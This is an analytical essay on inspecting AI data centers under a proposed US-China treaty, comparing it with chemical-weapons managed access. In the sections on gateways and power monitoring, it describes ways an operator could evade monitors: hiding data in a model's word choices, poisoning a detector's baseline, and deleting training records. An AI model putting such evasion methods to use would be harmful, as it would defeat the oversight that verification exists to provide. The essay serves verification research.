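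*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a halt to the development of AI much smarter than humans. A country would have to admit challenge inspectors within 24 hours of the decision to inspect, while the chemical treaty allows up to 108 hours after inspectors arrive in the country. Until the inspectors were admitted, officials from a member state could search people and vehicles leaving the site. The inspected country would have a say in choosing the inspectors and would receive at most 20 such inspections a year.

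The draft sets strict time limits but makes inspections easy to refuse. An Executive Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China. Read literally, the draft would let either country block an inspection of its own sites, whereas the chemical treaty gives the accused state no vote.

Scher and colleagues would also allow lighter routine monitoring at sensitive sites, such as military and intelligence data centers, where foreign inspectors might get less physical access. They propose the treaty because they fear human extinction, but they still expect governments to insist on protecting some secrets.

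### What a foreign inspector could learn

How much an inspection reveals depends on what the inspectors are allowed to do. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes visits to data centers from visits to AI developers. At a data center, inspectors would assess the size of the site and check its hardware. At a developer, they would interview staff, audit records and perhaps review code. The table separates a walk through a data center from an inspection with this fuller access.

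| Secret | A walk through the data center | Access to computers, records or staff |
|---|---|---|
| Number and layout of chips | Yes | Yes |
| Model weights | No | Yes, in full, if an inspector can copy the files |
| Training methods | Hardly anything | Yes |
| Customers' data | No | Possibly |
| Military and intelligence work | Perhaps that it exists, from guards or closed areas | Possibly what it is |
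| Security weaknesses | Physical ones, and some of the equipment in use | Many |

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) argue that the walk would be very unlikely to reveal a highly sensitive secret. They expect an inspector using only human senses to notice the building's layout, its hardware and how the hardware is connected, all of which the inspector came to see. This is convincing for an ordinary commercial site. Harack and colleagues accept that an army might feel differently, because it may not want a rival to know where it keeps chips that its forces depend on.

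A large model has hundreds of billions or even trillions of weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which is far too many for an inspector to memorise from a screen. But an inspector who managed to plug in a device could copy them, because a trillion numbers at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on a memory card smaller than a postage stamp. An inspector might also notice something that helps hackers get in later.

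Belfield (2024) reported in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that no AI company had yet reached the third of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research organisation. A company at that level could probably stop cybercrime groups and disloyal employees, but not a leading state's intelligence service. Companies may have improved in the two years since then. A visitor who learned which network equipment a site used, or where its cameras did not reach, could still do damage after going home.

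Training methods are the opposite case, because a good idea can be short enough to remember. Nobody could learn a method by walking past the chips, but reading the code or talking to an engineer might be enough. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, a model design published openly in 2017, cut the computation needed for training about sevenfold. That equaled roughly two years of ordinary progress.

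Testing a stolen idea can also take little computing power. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of the innovations behind two models, the American Llama 3 and the Chinese DeepSeek-V3. Developers had worked out around half of the innovations with less computing power than that of eight H100s, a common AI chip.

Data centers often serve many customers at once, and a rack of chips looks the same whether it is running a chatbot or analysing satellite pictures for an intelligence agency. An inspector would need records, or access to the machines, to tell the difference. Even a bare log of which customer used how many chips, and when, could show that an agency had been unusually busy before a crisis.

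Harack and colleagues point out that the same AI hardware can do many kinds of computation, so inspectors can infer little about its use from its quantity. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspections as possible today but notes that they cannot provide continuous monitoring. An inspector who counts the chips at a site would not learn what they were running the day before.

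To find out whether an AI laboratory was breaking a treaty, an inspector would have to examine its computations. The secret aircraft in the Nevada hangar had nothing to do with nerve gas, so the hosts could cover it and show the inspectors everything else. In an AI laboratory, the training run that inspectors suspect of breaking the treaty may itself be secret, in which case the hosts could not hide it and still let the inspectors check it.

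Researchers are working on tools to check a computation without exposing it. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) thought that most of these tools needed years of further work. They suggested that inspectors with more access could often do without them. If so, an agreement reached soon would have to be more intrusive than a later one.

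### The American case

Suppose a treaty limits the size of training runs, and American intelligence suspects that a private cloud company in western China is exceeding the limit at a data center it shares with the Chinese army. Washington would want inspectors to count the chips, compare the total with the site's electricity use, read the logs of recent jobs and interview the engineers.

Because the United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, it would also want to know where China's chips came from, though that would be outside the AI treaty. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) sets out ways to check where exported chips end up, including live video tours of data centers that an auditor directs, and presents export controls as a chance to test methods for future AI agreements.

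Chinese officials would have good reason to dislike chip inspections while American export controls were in force. Inspectors counting chips for the treaty would also learn how many American chips had got past the controls and how far Chinese chips had replaced American ones. American officials could use both facts to tighten the controls.

In return, China could request an inspection of a site in Texas where an American company trains its next model and rents computing power to the Pentagon. Washington could probably accept a chip count there. It would be much less willing to let inspectors read the training code, see military customers' logs or question engineers whom a foreign intelligence service might later try to recruit.

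The American lead in AI is short enough for a single leak to matter. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They list the loss of that lead and the risk of exposing sensitive information among the drawbacks of the treaty they propose.

The owner of the Texas site could also object. The Fourth Amendment would protect a private AI company as it protects a private chemical company, and Congress would again have to decide what kind of warrant an inspection required. Congress might also give the president the power to refuse inspections, as it did in the chemical weapons law of 1998.

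### The Chinese case

China's main worry might be a secret American government project. Scher lists a "secret Manhattan Project", a covert state effort to build superintelligence, among the three main threats to a treaty restricting AI research. The United States would be an obvious suspect because it built the first atomic bombs in the original Manhattan Project and has the leading AI companies.

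Beijing would therefore want access to national laboratories, intelligence agencies' data centers and companies with large government contracts. Counting chips at commercial sites would not be enough, because the project could be somewhere the United States had never declared. Harack and colleagues explain that such a fear is hard to remove because a state cannot easily prove that no other team exists, even if it shows inspectors what one team is doing.

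These are the kinds of places the Pentagon most wanted to protect in 1991. An American president would probably be at least as reluctant to open them to a team that Beijing had helped choose.

China would also have secrets to protect, probably including its military data centers and any work its AI companies did for the army or the security services. It might also want to hide how many chips it had, since an accurate count would be useful to the United States whether it was low or high. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to particular companies, and attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming their owners. If the true Chinese total is close to that last figure, an accurate count would confirm how far behind China is. If it is much higher, Washington would learn that its export controls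 had failed.

Interviews would make both governments nervous. Under the draft treaty, members are asked to offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, which makes sense for finding hidden projects. But to a security service, an interview with foreign inspectors followed by an offer of asylum would look much like recruiting a spy.

A refusal to show something would be hard to interpret. Harack and colleagues give the example of Saddam Hussein, who obstructed UN inspectors because he feared they would learn about the forces that protected his regime. If China closed the army's half of the data center, American officials would not know whether it was hiding a forbidden training run or an ordinary military secret.

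### Compared with the chemical weapons talks

Parts of the AI problem closely resemble the one negotiators faced in the 1980s. A chemical plant could make paint or nerve agent, and a data center can run a chatbot or train a forbidden model. Private companies own many of the sites that inspectors would want to see, but governments worry most about protecting military secrets.

AI companies may be harder to satisfy than the chemical companies were, because their commercial and military secrets are harder to separate. The same leading AI model can write software for a bank and find security holes for an intelligence agency, so its weights are both a trade secret and a military secret.

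There are also far fewer important AI sites than there were chemical plants. Belfield thinks that regulators of the most advanced AI could concentrate on five to ten companies worldwide. Finding large data centers does not require a defector. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably find those that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s.

Smaller sites are much harder to find. The draft treaty would require monitoring of any group of more than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. The smallest site that satellites can reliably find is about 600 times larger than the smallest one the treaty would cover. Challenge inspections would be most useful for sites between those two sizes, but someone must first suspect a site.

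Having few large sites also makes each inspection riskier for the host. An inspector who visited one American chemical plant saw a tiny part of the industry, but one with full access to the campus where a company trains its best model could learn most of what the company would want to hide.

The AI race also moves much faster. The chemical negotiators took almost nine years to get from the American draft to a signed treaty, and a secret aircraft could still be worth protecting afterward. AI models go out of date within months, so what an inspector learns will soon be worth less, but until then it may be enough for a rival to catch up completely.

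Delay would also affect AI inspections differently. The chemical treaty's five days may be too short to clean a nerve agent plant, but an operator can delete the records of a training run in minutes. Moving tens of thousands of chips takes much longer, so inspectors who arrived after five days could probably still count the chips but might find no trace of how they had been used.

The greatest difference is that a rival can copy some AI secrets in full. Someone who analysed the coating of a stealth aircraft would learn part of the recipe, but their country would still have to build a factory and an aircraft. Someone who copies a model's weights has the model and needs only enough chips to run it. The owner may not notice the theft, because the original stays in place.

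### Official positions at the end of 2026

The American and Chinese governments are talking about AI risks but have not announced any agreement on inspections. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) mentions one early step, a November 2024 agreement on the use of AI in nuclear command and control.

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a new dialogue about AI in Beijing in May 2026. China announced it as a formal result of the summit, but the United States at first issued no matching statement, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The analysis also warned that concerns about access, verification and relative advantage could disrupt the talks.

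By September, fear of catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump and Xi's next meeting, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). At that meeting in Washington, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

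*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes official texts from both governments that describe the talks in nearly identical terms. The White House calls them a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using Trump's preferred name for AI, while China's State Council calls them an AI dialogue. Both promise an exchange of views on risks and benefits, and neither quoted passage mentions verification.

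Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said that the technology must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). This difference does not show that China would be more willing to accept inspectors, because a government can take the risk seriously and still not want Americans in its data centers.

In late November Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen and agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side explained how this would work. Inspectors would find the promise very hard to check. Harack and colleagues consider AI weapons one of the hardest things to verify, because an army would have to reveal how its weapons behave.

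Vice President JD Vance has expressed the American doubt about restraint most directly. Asked about a pause, he said he did not know, and wondered, "does the People's Republic of China not take a pause?" *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a technical paper on verification, quotes the remark. Inspections are meant to answer this question, but Vance's asking it is not evidence that he would admit Chinese inspectors to get an answer.

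Outside government, scholars from both countries have started to work on the details together. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, discuss how to turn broad goals into specific claims that each side could check. They say that practical arrangements acceptable to both will need more research, testing, and contact with governments and industry. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends a more modest start, in which the two countries would share limited information about emerging threats and ways of testing models for dangerous abilities. Neither country would have to admit the other's inspectors to do this.

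### Evaluators from home and inspectors from abroad

Some leaders and staff at AI companies want more outside control. On 28 July 2026, leading figures from the major developers asked the American government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development, according to *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* in the newsletter amodo.

In the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, proposes a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the leading laboratories and let the government block risky training. He opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to the Axios article *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

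An American company that welcomed domestic evaluators might still refuse Chinese ones, and the US government almost certainly would. With domestic evaluators, the company worries about delay, cost, leaks to competitors and officials gaining power over its business, and it can take many of these complaints to a court or to Congress. Foreign inspectors might also spy for a rival state, and an American court can do little about that once they have gone home.

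American evaluators would do little to reassure Beijing, because they would answer to American law and report to American officials. If the American government were running a secret project of its own, it could keep the evaluators away from it.

The United States and China could still prepare for inspections. Belfield suggests starting with national rules and audits, and trying international inspections of data centers later. A laboratory that had worked with American evaluators for a few years would know better what a visitor could see and what it really needed to hide. Staff at Britain's nuclear weapons sites learned this from practice inspections around 1990.

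Britain is again pressing for an international agreement. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The announcement from the UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026), says that Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Washington and Beijing might both accept independent checks by their own national bodies, but they would find it much harder to agree to checks by inspectors from other countries.

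### Why they might accept inspections anyway

A government may decide that a rival's hidden project is more dangerous than letting in foreign inspectors. Washington never faced an extreme form of that choice in the chemical talks, because if the Soviet Union had secretly kept nerve gas, the United States could still have deterred an attack with nuclear weapons. There may be no such substitute for the most advanced AI.

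American officials might come to believe a secret Chinese laboratory could overtake every American one, or could lose control of its own system. It might then seem reasonable to expose some American training methods to inspectors in order to find out whether such a laboratory exists. Chinese officials could reason the same way about a secret American laboratory. Scher and colleagues expect each country to assume that the other is hiding chips unless inspectors can look for them.

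The Center for American Progress, an American think tank, argued before the September summit that the two countries could together give methods of controlling AI time to catch up. According to amodo, verification would let both slow down without naively trusting each other.

All of this depends on what the leaders believe. A president who sees AI mainly as a race to win has little reason to give up American secrets in return for inspections. Harack and colleagues also mention a pessimistic reading of history, in which states have never significantly restrained an important military technology that had no substitute. If that is right, AI's importance would make verification more valuable but also make each country less willing to stop developing AI.

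Inspections may give away less than they first appear to, at least for hardware. Harack and colleagues observe that an inspection gives nothing away if the other side's satellites and spies have already discovered everything it would show. Both countries can photograph each other's largest data centers from space. Letting inspectors confirm roughly how many chips are inside would reveal something more, but much less than letting them read the code.

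The United States and the Soviet Union also accepted inspections after decades of distrust. Under the 1987 missile treaty, each country's inspectors visited the other's missile bases, which Harack and colleagues consider much more sensitive than data centers.

But those bases were on an agreed list, and the two governments accepted only managed access for sites that nobody had declared. The precedent is therefore encouraging for visits to large, declared data centers, but it offers much less support for the idea that either country would open a secret military data center at a day's notice.

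## How far managed access would work at an AI data center

Suppose China requests an inspection, under a treaty limiting the size of training runs, of a Texas data center that an American company shares with the Pentagon. The hosts would want the protections of the chemical treaty: a negotiated perimeter, covers over sensitive equipment, random selective access, instruments that reveal little, and the chance to offer other proof of compliance where they keep inspectors out. Each has some counterpart at a data center, but how well it works depends on whether the inspectors are looking for chips or trying to learn what the chips have computed.

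### Counting chips and checking computations

Looking for chips is much like looking for a chemical plant, because chips are physical objects and slow to move in large numbers. Scher and Thiergart think counting them could start at once. Inspectors would visit data centers, count the chips and install security cameras to make sure they stayed there. Hosts would still find this intrusive. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* rates even a remote video tour, with an auditor directing the camera, as relatively invasive.

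Undeclared sites are harder. The large facilities that Epoch AI has identified hold only about 15 per cent of the world's frontier AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as violations come to need less computing power, the search for hidden sites will be the first part of an AI treaty to fail, because a small site looks like an ordinary building and employs few people who might talk. Inspectors would need a tip, as at the disguised paint factory.

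Inspectors could not tell by examining a chip whether it trained a forbidden model last week or answered customers' questions, because neither task leaves a residue like the one that might remain in a scrubbed chemical reactor. The evidence is in files, and an operator can copy the finished model to a disk, delete the rest and load permitted software well within the chemical treaty's five days, or even within 24 hours. Wasil and colleagues concluded in 2024 that inspectors would probably need chips that keep activity logs to detect unauthorised training.

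Someone must therefore preserve the evidence before anyone suspects a violation, in a form that the operator cannot secretly change. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) studies 99 verification mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties and recommends continuous monitoring for AI, with on-site inspections as a backstop. It also proposes that anomalies in the data trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to accuse another. Having to make that accusation is one obstacle to using the chemical treaty's inspection right. Automatic triggers would remove it for AI, provided false alarms were not so common that everyone ignored them.

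### The perimeter and the exits

The perimeter of a chemical site is a line on a map. For a data center, the negotiators would also have to agree on a boundary in the network, because a fence still matters for chips but data crosses it by cable.

Harack and colleagues describe boundaries of several sizes, which could enclose a group of a few hundred chips, a container or a whole building. The Texas hosts might offer a boundary around the company's training machines but not the Pentagon's. Chinese inspectors would then want proof that no cable connected the two sets of machines. Even with that proof, they would not know what the Pentagon's machines were doing. Harack and colleagues advise governments not to put AI facilities beside other sensitive equipment, such as advanced military hardware. Either country could follow this advice now, without an agreement.

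The 1987 missile treaty is an encouraging precedent for exit monitoring. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recount that thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Guards at a data center could watch for chips in the same way, but they wouldn't see a trained model leave through an optical fibre.

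*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes a gateway that all traffic in and out would have to pass through. The gateway would compute a hash of the traffic, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data but does not reveal its contents. The Chinese monitors would receive only the hashes, and the American operator would store the data. The monitors could later pick a hash and require the operator to deliver the matching data to a secure facility for checking. If the operator had deleted the data, its failure to deliver would itself be suspicious, like a gap in a factory's pipework. Splitters on the fibre would let the Americans confirm that only hashes reached the monitors.

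The gateway would still leak. AI models generate text partly at random, and an operator could hide a message in the word choices. The paper estimates that about a tenth of a bit per token (a word or part of a word) could get past the checks. If 200,000 chips each produced 2,000 tokens a second, 40 million bits a second could leak, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This is a worst case, and making the model's calculations exactly repeatable would reduce the leak. But the gateway is still only a design, and it could detect forbidden work only indirectly, when the results leave the building.

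Scher and Thiergart suggest a cruder method that might suit a nervous host better. Chips that train a large model together must exchange huge amounts of data, while chips that answer users' questions send out very little. Inspectors could check that each group of, say, 128 chips had fast connections inside the group and only a slow one to the outside. They would have to examine the cables but not read any code. The slow connection would also hinder a thief trying to copy the weights over the network. But developers keep finding ways to train models over slower connections, so a limit that works when governments sign a treaty might not work a few years later.

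### Covers and sealed calculations

Covers work well for hiding what an inspector could otherwise see. The hosts could turn off screens and cover labels and network equipment that might help a hacker. They would need a size rule like the one in the British practice inspections, where the hosts covered only things too small to hide a violation. Such a rule is difficult to apply at a data center, because the monitoring threshold in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is 16 H100 chips, which fit in two ordinary servers, and one covered cabinet could hold more than that.

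A cover is no use when the inspectors need to check what the host wants to hide. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data center for such cases, which the two countries would build and guard together. The Texas site would produce hashes as it worked, and the company would later send the encrypted data to the neutral site. There, a program would confirm that the data matched the hashes and test whether the work had followed the rules, and only the result would leave the site. China could keep some of its tests secret so that the company could not prepare for them.

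Tools that let inspectors check a secret without seeing it would, if they worked, be much better than a shroud. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) presents such tools as a way to make rules credible without exposing the secrets of states or companies.

A sealed test, in which a program answers only yes or no, has drawbacks that chemists already know from their blinded instruments. If the program reports a violation, the cause could be cheating, a software fault or a mistake in the test, and someone may have to look at the secret data to find out which. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that chemical inspectors can check for a substance such as sarin, whereas AI inspectors may have to judge whether a capability is dangerous. A sealed test therefore suits a limit on the size of training runs better than a ban on dangerous models.

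A government could also learn a good deal by asking many cleverly chosen yes-or-no questions. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) wants experts to test how much a system reveals after repeated questions, and when an adversary combines the answers with satellite images and other information.

### Listening to the power supply

Inspectors may be able to tell what a chip is doing from its electric current, without reading its files. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. A program learned to recognise the permitted activity (running a trained model or sitting idle) and flagged anything else. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second stretches that contained training, even when Kimpson disguised the training in one of five ways, such as alternating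 it with permitted activity. In continuous use, it caught all 188 hidden training episodes that Kimpson scored, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

These results are impressive, but they come from one chip, a small model and an operator who did not adapt to the detector. At the same rate, a site with 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Monitors could probably handle this by looking for many alarms at once, since a large training run would set off thousands, but Kimpson did not test that.

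The method also depends on the host being honest at the start, because inspectors must first record the permitted work on the host's own chips, and the host could secretly train a model during the recording. When Kimpson added a minute and a half of training to the half hour of recordings that set the alarm level, the detector missed one kind of hidden training completely and gave no sign that anything was wrong.

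The probe might even create a new leak. Harack and colleagues warn that power readings taken 1,000 times a second can carry data out of a chip that is otherwise well protected, and Kimpson's probe took almost 200,000 a second. An American company would probably insist on a sealed device that reported only alarms and not the readings, so Chinese inspectors would have to trust the device.

### Choosing servers at random

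Random selective access should work better at a data center than it did in the British weapons building, where inspectors could enter 8 of 40 zones and had an 80 per cent chance of missing anything hidden in a single zone. A data center has thousands of similar machines, and inspectors can learn a lot by checking a small share of them.

Suppose the Texas site has 100,000 chips in 12,500 servers, and the operator has altered 125 of the servers, or 1 per cent, to hide a training run. Each random check has a 99 per cent chance of missing the altered servers. The chance that *n* checks all miss them is 0.99ⁿ, which falls just below 5 per cent at 299 checks. The inspectors therefore need about 299 checks for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one altered server. If the operator has altered 5 per cent of the servers, they need about 59 checks.

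| Share of servers altered | Checks needed if each check always detects an alteration | Checks needed if it does so half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 5% | 59 | 119 |

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the size of a large site. The 299 servers are only 2.4 per cent of the total here, so the host would expose much less than the 20 per cent that the British offered. But the method is likely to find only fairly large violations. One per cent of this site is 1,000 chips, more than sixty times the 16 that the draft treaty would leave unmonitored. If only one server had been altered, the inspectors would have a 2.4 per cent chance of finding it.

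The figures in the middle column are correct only if a check always distinguishes an altered server from an unaltered one. Counting the chips in a cabinet, for example, doesn't show what software they run. The inspectors must also choose which servers to check from a complete list, and the operator must not be able to undo the alteration before they arrive.

That last condition is realistic for hardware. If the operator has added a hidden network card to 125 servers, someone must go to each server to remove it, and guards may notice. With software, the operator can restore the permitted version on every server while the inspectors are still at the airport. The 299 checks would then find no violation, and neither would a check of all 12,500 servers.

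To learn what ran last week, inspectors would have to sample last week's records. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* calculates the odds of catching a misreported record by sampling hashed traffic. If the operator has misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks have a 96 per cent chance of catching at least one misreported record.

No calculation can show that 95 per cent is enough. Daley recalls that in early 1963, during talks on banning nuclear tests, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

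### Re-running work as other proof

For AI, the host's duty to offer other proof where it restricts access would probably have to do most of the work.

In the scheme described in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), the operator declares the jobs that its chips have run. Inspectors check that the declarations are true and that the declared jobs account for all the computing power at the site. The Texas site's 100,000 chips supply 2.4 million chip-hours a day. If the company can prove what happened in 2.3 million of them, the rest is equivalent to about 4,200 chips running around the clock on unknown work.

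Inspectors could test a declaration by rerunning part of the job on machines that both sides trust and comparing the results. Repeating a whole training run would be far too expensive, but *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a way to check a piece of one. It is meant for customers who pay a company to adapt a model and want to know that the work was done honestly. During training, the company saves the values that pass between blocks of the model's layers and gives the customer hashes of them. The customer can later choose a block and have secure hardware repeat its calculations. A treaty could use the same idea.

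A hostile government would be harder to check than a lazy supplier. Two runs of the same calculation can differ in their last digits, so inspectors must tolerate small differences, and a cheat can hide information in them. A cheat could also design a fake job that would pass when inspectors repeated part of it. Baker and colleagues list detecting such fakes among the problems researchers still have to solve.

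The two countries would also have to agree on where to put the trusted machines. China might suspect tampering if the machines were in the United States, and an American company would be very unlikely to send its model weights to a building in China. Scher and Thiergart call machines that both sides trust "a tall order".

### How soon the methods could be ready

The estimates vary widely, partly because they cover different things.

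| Method | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and installing cameras | Possible at once, given access | Scher and Thiergart |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Little preparation needed, but uncertain results | Baker and colleagues |
| Monitoring devices outside the chips | Perhaps several months of focused work | Harack and colleagues |
| Sealed processors that monitor each chip | 2–5 years | Scher and Thiergart |
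| Meters built into new chips | 18 months to 4 years to develop, then 4 years to spread | *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* |
| Checking rules on data center computations as a whole | Not possible in 2025; possible after five years of serious effort | Harack and colleagues |

The shorter estimates warrant some caution. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical methods, including those that use devices outside the chips, until research advances substantially. Scher and Thiergart assume political will like that in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and report low confidence in most of their figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 mechanisms and finds that those a treaty would need most are the least mature. *If you can't trust then verify*, an August 2026 introduction to one proposed verification scheme,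 noted that many of the scheme's parts still needed extensive work.

An agreement in the next year or two would therefore have to rely on chip counts, cameras, interviews and a good deal of direct access to the machines.

### The American fears of 1991

The Pentagon feared that a search for chemical weapons would expose secrets about its stealth aircraft. Sealed calculations, if they worked as intended, would remove much of the similar risk at an AI data center, because inspectors would receive a result without handling the data. For a simple chip count, the hosts could search visitors for electronic devices and keep them away from the keyboards.

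Commercial secrets should also be easier to protect than they were in the chemical industry, where companies had to rely largely on inspectors to keep them confidential. Belfield would inspect only the largest groups of chips and design the visits to protect trade secrets. He notes that in the 1990s American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing such secrets.

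The theft of model weights is much harder to prevent, because re-running a job on trusted machines means giving those machines the company's code, data and weights. Harack and colleagues cite a RAND study which found that few institutions, if any, could withstand a sustained attack by the world's most capable attackers. A neutral data center that held both countries' best models would be an obvious target. The company could reduce the risk by allowing checks only on small pieces of a model, or only inside its own building under joint guard.

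The host would also still fear exposing military work. At a chemical site, the host can close one room and inspectors can still learn something from the rest, but the accounts at the Texas site have to cover every chip. If the treaty exempted the Pentagon's servers, a secret training run could move there. A sealed check might confirm that a military job was not forbidden training, without revealing what the job was for. But monitors could still see from the records how busy the Pentagon was, and Daley adds that they could learn how quickly a country can mobilise its chips and which sites support national security work.

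Harack and colleagues suggest that inspectors could examine a data center housed in a container, fit it with monitoring equipment and then let the army move it to a secret location. This would address the fear that a rival might find and attack the chips. But precisely timed sensor readings could reveal the location, for example by recording a loud noise that other instruments also detected, and the idea needs more research.

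Software that can spot a hidden training run can also find military secrets in the same records, so better analysis does not necessarily calm these fears. As Daley explains, a host has to consider what a rival might learn from stored data with future AI systems. If the host then shares less, the other side becomes less certain that the host is complying and asks for more access.

Continuous monitoring would also remove the delay that the Pentagon wanted in 1991. The Pentagon would have no time to hide its secrets, although a cheat would have no time to erase a training run either.
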